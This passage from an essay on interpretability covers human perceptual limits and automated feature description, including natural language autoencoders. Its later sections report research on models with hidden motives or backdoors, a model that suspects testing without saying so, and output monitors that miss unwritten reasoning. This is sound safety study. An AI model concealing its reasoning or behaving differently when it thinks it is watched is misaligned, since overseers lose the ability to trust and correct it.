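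This is good evidence that beginners were missing differences their eyes could detect. But the study combined a better display with better training, so the overall gain doesn't show how much each contributed. The study also used categories that experts can already recognize, and it exaggerated them with an adversarially trained network. Exaggerating a standard network's features might only produce stronger noise.

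### Did different colors improve understanding?

The CUE model in *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang et al., 2025) separates the steps between seeing an explanation and understanding it into three properties. *Legibility* is how clearly people can perceive the parts of an explanation, *readability* is how easily they can process its content, and *interpretability* is how well it lets them reason about what the AI model did. A heat map with faint colors has poor legibility. A decision tree with 20 levels may be legible but hard to process.

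One study tested heat maps in three color schemes on 455 people, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment, mostly color blindness. Each person saw 16 images with heat maps, judged whether the classifier's answer was right, and rated their confidence and effort.

People were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance, but their average confidence was 73%. Their average recall and inverse recall were 0.70 and 0.33, which gives an informedness of 0.03. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between color schemes, or between people with and without impairments, but those with impairments were less confident and reported more effort. Both gaps were larger with Cividis, a scheme designed for color-blind people, than with an ordinary blue-white-red scheme.

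Labarta and colleagues take the results as support for CUE, because changing the colors affected people's experience but not their accuracy. The accuracy result is weak evidence, since people who are already guessing can't do much worse when a picture becomes harder to see. Cividis also didn't make the task feel easier for the people it was meant to help, so the study didn't test whether easier viewing improves understanding. The heat maps may have been unfaithful, or may have contained too little information to show whether an answer was right. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate faithfulness from the other causes.

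A better test would start with heat maps that let people predict a classifier's answers well above chance. Researchers could then blur the maps, which should lower people's accuracy if legibility matters, and restore them to see whether accuracy recovers.

### Which evidence can separate the explanations?

The case for a perceptual bottleneck is strongest for features that are coherent but subtle. The beginners in Talbot and colleagues' study learned to use differences they had been missing, and the subtle changes in Veerabadran and colleagues' images influenced people who might have dismissed them as noise. Long clips are also hard to compare from memory, since people remember simple tones less well than colors after about 8 seconds. A researcher who finds nothing in a set of clips might therefore succeed after amplifying the relevant part, replaying clips back to back and practicing for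 a few weeks. No one seems to have tried an audio version of Talbot and colleagues' training.

The evidence against blaming human perception comes from experiments in which perception stayed the same but the outcome changed. The same two researchers judged far more features interpretable in game-playing agents that had trained on more levels. Adversarial training of networks made both their visual and auditory metamers easier for people to recognize. Also, the metamers from late layers that people failed to recognize were unrecognizable to other networks, which is hard to explain by a limit specific to human senses.

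For late metamers, the most useful evidence comes from comparing smoothing with retraining and from the tests on other networks, because each changes one thing. Together they make it unlikely that poor rendering or weak memory is the main cause. They can't distinguish mixed patterns from patterns the senses discard, since adversarial training may reduce both. Researchers could try to do this by splitting an adversarial change into features with an SAE and rendering each feature alone. If people recognized the separate features, the noise would have come from mixing them. If each feature still looked like noise, and another network could use it, the human senses would be the more likely limit.

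No such comparison exists for the natural clips that activate an audio feature. The listening studies of music and speech features played the clips in only one way, so a listener who heard nothing in common may have forgotten the first clip, or the clips may have had nothing in common. Researchers could help test whether memory was part of the problem by letting only half the listeners replay clips back to back. If replaying didn't help, they could add a feature with a known pattern, such as a fixed pulse rate, to check whether listeners can find a pattern when there is one.

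## Can AI models do the looking and listening for people?

An AI model can take in nine recordings as a single input, so it doesn't have to remember the first while playing the rest, and it can work through thousands of features without a break. Researchers increasingly use these models to describe features and test the descriptions. But the models learned their words from people, and people usually have to understand what the models write, so automation may only shift the human limit from perception to language and understanding.

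### Describe, predict, compare

Most automated interpretation follows a procedure that Bills and colleagues introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), where GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2. A program collects inputs that activate a feature and marks how active the feature was on each token. One AI model, the describer, uses these to write a short description of the feature. Another, the judge, receives only the description and some new inputs, and predicts the feature's activation on each. The program then runs the new inputs through the network under study and compares the predictions with the real activations, for example by computing their correlation. In a simpler version, the judge only predicts whether each input will activate the feature.

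Suppose an audio feature responds to low, rough bursts of sound, but the clips that activate it most are all of large dogs. The describer writes "dog barking", and anyone who played the clips would agree. The table shows the feature's real activations on six new clips, and what a judge might predict from this description and from a better one.

| New clip | Predicted from "dog barking" | Predicted from "low, rough burst" | Real activation |
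|---|---|---|---|
| Large dog barking | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Small dog yapping | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Dog whining | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Person coughing | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Door slamming | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Rain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions from "dog barking" have a correlation of 0.06 with the real activations, compared with 0.97 for "low, rough burst". The mistake is visible because the new clips include a small dog and a cough. If they had been three large dogs and three recordings of rain, "dog barking" would have scored almost perfectly.

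The choice of test items also affects how to interpret the best recent results. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on the neurons of a Qwen language model before describing them. Given these descriptions, a judge could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, which made the test easy. Even a description as broad as "the western United States" would probably pass for a neuron that responds to Colorado, because few random passages mention the region.

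Tigges and colleagues also ran harder tests. They removed a neuron and substituted the judge's word-by-word predictions of its strong activations, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Text written from the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A vague description would be much less likely to pass these tests.

The descriptions work best for strong activations, as do people's guesses about images. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because when the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations on each input, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

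When Koriagin and colleagues used Gemini as both describer and judge, it did far worse on speech features than on text features.

### Choosing a label from a list

A program can also label a feature without writing anything, by using a model such as CLAP that represents sounds and text as points in a shared space. It compares the average position s of the feature's top clips with the position w of each candidate label:

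similarity = (s · w) / (‖s‖ ‖w‖)

Suppose s is (0.8, 0.6), "dog" is (1, 0) and "rain" is (0, 1). The similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the program chooses "dog". If someone adds "cough" at (0.6, 0.8), its similarity is 0.96, so the program chooses "cough" instead. The program always returns the most similar label on the list, even if none of the labels is right.

Researchers have developed this approach furthest for images. *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* (2024) explains how to extend it to vision models that never learned from text, by training a small network that maps their output into CLIP's space. The labels then inherit CLIP's biases, and labels in an audio version would inherit CLAP's. For example, if CLAP put barks and coughs at nearly the same point, no list of labels could separate them.

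A measure of image similarity can also replace the human participants in an interpretability test. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel gave the forced-choice task to a program that measures how alike two images look to people. The program picks the new image that better resembles the strongly activating examples. The researchers report that its scores correlated well with people's.

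Such a measure lets researchers test far more units than they could with volunteers. But because it imitates human judgments of similarity, it estimates how well people would do and can't reveal a pattern that people would miss. An audio version would need to imitate listeners' judgments of which sounds are alike.

### Labels built from measurements

*Symbolic concept induction* searches for a logical combination of simple tags that fits a neuron. In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Das and Hitzler (2026) applied it to two small networks, one that recognizes five musical genres and one that recognizes five instruments. They cut the music into three-second segments, measured 57 acoustic properties of each, and turned eight of them into pairs of tags. For example, a segment in the top quarter for energy was tagged "Loud", one in the bottom quarter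 was tagged "Soft", and the rest got neither.

For each of the 32 neurons in a network's last hidden layer, the researchers separated the audio segments that activated it to at least 60% of its maximum from those that activated it to 20% or less. A program then looked for a label, a combination of tags such as "Bright and not Rich", that covered the first group and excluded the second. A label passed if at least five of ten new segments matching it strongly activated the neuron. The researchers then ran a statistical test on the passing labels with further recordings.

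In the genre network, nine labels passed the first test and seven of those also passed the second, which is 22% of the neurons. In the instrument network, ten passed the first test and nine of those also passed the second, which is 28%. The comparable figures are 30% to 45% in similar studies of images and 36% in one study of text.

Neuron 12 in the genre network was labelled "Crisp and Smooth". It activated strongly on 70% of the matching segments and 10% of the others, but in the second test its activations on matching and non-matching segments did not differ significantly (p = 0.56). Ten segments are too few to be sure of a label. A neuron that responds to only 30% of matching segments still has a 15% chance of responding to at least five out of ten, so with 32 neurons some labels will pass by luck. The second test was also small, since its statistics imply about ten segments in each group,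 so the label might still be partly right.

Labels like these also look easier to understand than they are. "Smooth" means the waveform rarely crosses zero, and "Crisp" means its energy extends to high frequencies. Das and Hitzler describe the tags as stand-ins for relative acoustic behavior and have not yet tested whether listeners find them meaningful. The networks' only input was the same 57 measurements the tags are based on, so the tags would probably fit a model that learned from raw sound less well. Two of the confirmed genre neurons have the same label, "Pure and Soft", so either they respond to the same thing or the tags are too coarse to separate them.

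### Turning activity directly into text

A *natural language autoencoder* does without examples and lists of labels. It translates a language model's activity at a single token into a few short passages of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, turns the activity h into a text z. The second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into activity ĥ(z), and training minimizes the average of

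‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

An SAE works much the same way, but with a list of active features in place of the text. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check the text directly. Instead, they count an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

Accuracy here is the share of the activity's variation that an autoencoder explains. If the activity's average squared distance from its mean is 0.50 and the average squared error is 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

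The formula doesn't require the text to make sense to a person. In some early runs, the verbalizer drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a model would be thinking about as it read a passage. After training, they paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. This suggests that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words, not in a private code.

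The explanations still contain many false statements. When a judge model checked their claims about the input text, about 64% of claims about its theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or other entity and 24% of claims that gave a specific detail. For example, one explanation of a passage on Korean historical records mentioned a chronicle that was not in the passage. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training. Claims that recur at several neighboring tokens are more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust them more.

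Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an explanation is true. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, researchers trained one autoencoder that started from ordinary summaries and another that started from deliberately false ones. The first explained 70% of the variation and the second 68%, but a judge model rated only 7.6% of the first's claims and 0.7% of the second's as true. The false summaries were still related to the passage and almost always quoted its last words correctly, which may have been enough for the reconstructor.

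Editing an explanation gives better evidence. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", but before it wrote the second, the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, turned both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. The edit worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse". But having the word "mouse" in the edit might simply have made the model more likely to write it. In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number but the instructions rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model choose odd numbers more often, which is harder to explain by a word in the edit making the model more likely to write that word.

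Other tools give shorter answers. The J++ lens, described in a recent update from Anthropic, outputs words for the concepts a model represents in its middle layers and filters out spurious ones. *Activation oracles* answer a researcher's questions about an activation, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question changed their own oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle why a model had given a particular answer to a question about electronic locks, the oracle gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names.

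### From investigations to monitors

These tools have helped explain model misbehavior. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the tools' explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language.

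In a harder test, an AI agent had to discover why a model with a hidden motive behaved as it did. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts their success rate at 12% to 15%, which is low but four to five times the rate with other tools.

Researchers also want to catch misbehavior as it happens. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, monitors that read only their output and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. A natural language autoencoder inspects activations, but it takes a lot of compute because it writes about 500 tokens for each token it explains.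 A researcher can therefore use it on only parts of a long transcript.

The method also can't be applied directly to models of sounds, movements or proteins, because the verbalizer is a copy of the model it describes, and a copy of a speech encoder or a protein model can't write English. Researchers would have to connect a separate language model and train it on sounds or proteins that already have descriptions, most of them written by people.

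### Where the human limit returns

An AI model that describes pictures or recordings can miss the same cues as a person. *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* gives an example in which heat maps on about nine pictures marked tree branches in the background. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instead described the faces and bodies of birds, a rabbit's face and a dog's body. Hiding everything except the active regions didn't help. Newer models probably do better. But people who caption a photograph of a bird on a branch tend to mention the bird, and a model trained on their captions will probably do the same. Captions of recordings are even less likely to mention a tone that a louder hum makes inaudible.

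Vocabulary is a less serious obstacle, because a description can be longer than one word. For the music feature that Singh and colleagues called "romantic poppy MIDI piano", a describer could write that every note falls within five milliseconds of the beat. A program could measure this even though a listener might struggle to hear it.

Automated scoring can also be circular. In the procedure from Bills and colleagues, the judge can't raise a score just by agreeing with the describer, because the real activations come from the network under study. But if both models use "metallic" for clips that people would call hissing, the label will predict activations well and still mislead readers. If the judge only rates whether a label suits the clips, the score doesn't use real activations, and an error that both models share can go unnoticed. Using a different model as judge would reduce both risks,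 though less so if the two models learned from similar data. Asking a few people to make the same predictions would test whether the labels mean the same thing to people as they do to the models.

Prediction and intervention can check a description that nobody can verify by ear. Suppose an AI model describes a feature as responding to a faint tone at 1050 Hz under a loud hum at 1000 Hz. Listeners can't confirm this because the hum masks the tone. A program can remove the tone from one copy of a recording and an equally faint tone at another frequency from a second copy. If the feature's activation falls from 8 to 1 in the first copy and stays at 8 in the second, the description has passed a good test.

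This works for a tone because a program can isolate it. For a less precise description, such as "a ship's engine", researchers would have to generate test sounds, and the generator could get them wrong. An image generator given the label "image of a ship" produced cartoonish ships unlike the photographs that had activated the feature. If the feature hadn't responded to them, either the label or the generated images could have been wrong.

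Intervention is less conclusive for descriptions of what a language model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. No one can observe this directly, so they compared how often the explanations showed signs of suspicion in different settings. The signs were more common in tests than in real use, and less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the explanations showed such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was suspicious. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the explanations showed less suspicion than the model's own writing did, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

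A describer may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes their behavior. Such a model may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it. Testing descriptions can't reveal a pattern that no describer has proposed.

People therefore still have to choose the comparisons, since the description "dog barking" seems right until someone includes a cough among the test sounds. They also have to check the automated graders. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand for signs that the model suspected a test, and agreed with their grader 97% of the time. People must also decide how much error is acceptable. A description that is right 95% of the time may be good enough for sorting features into groups, but not for accusing a model of deception. These decisions require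 little looking or listening, but the person making them has to understand what the description claims and how the test could have gone wrong.
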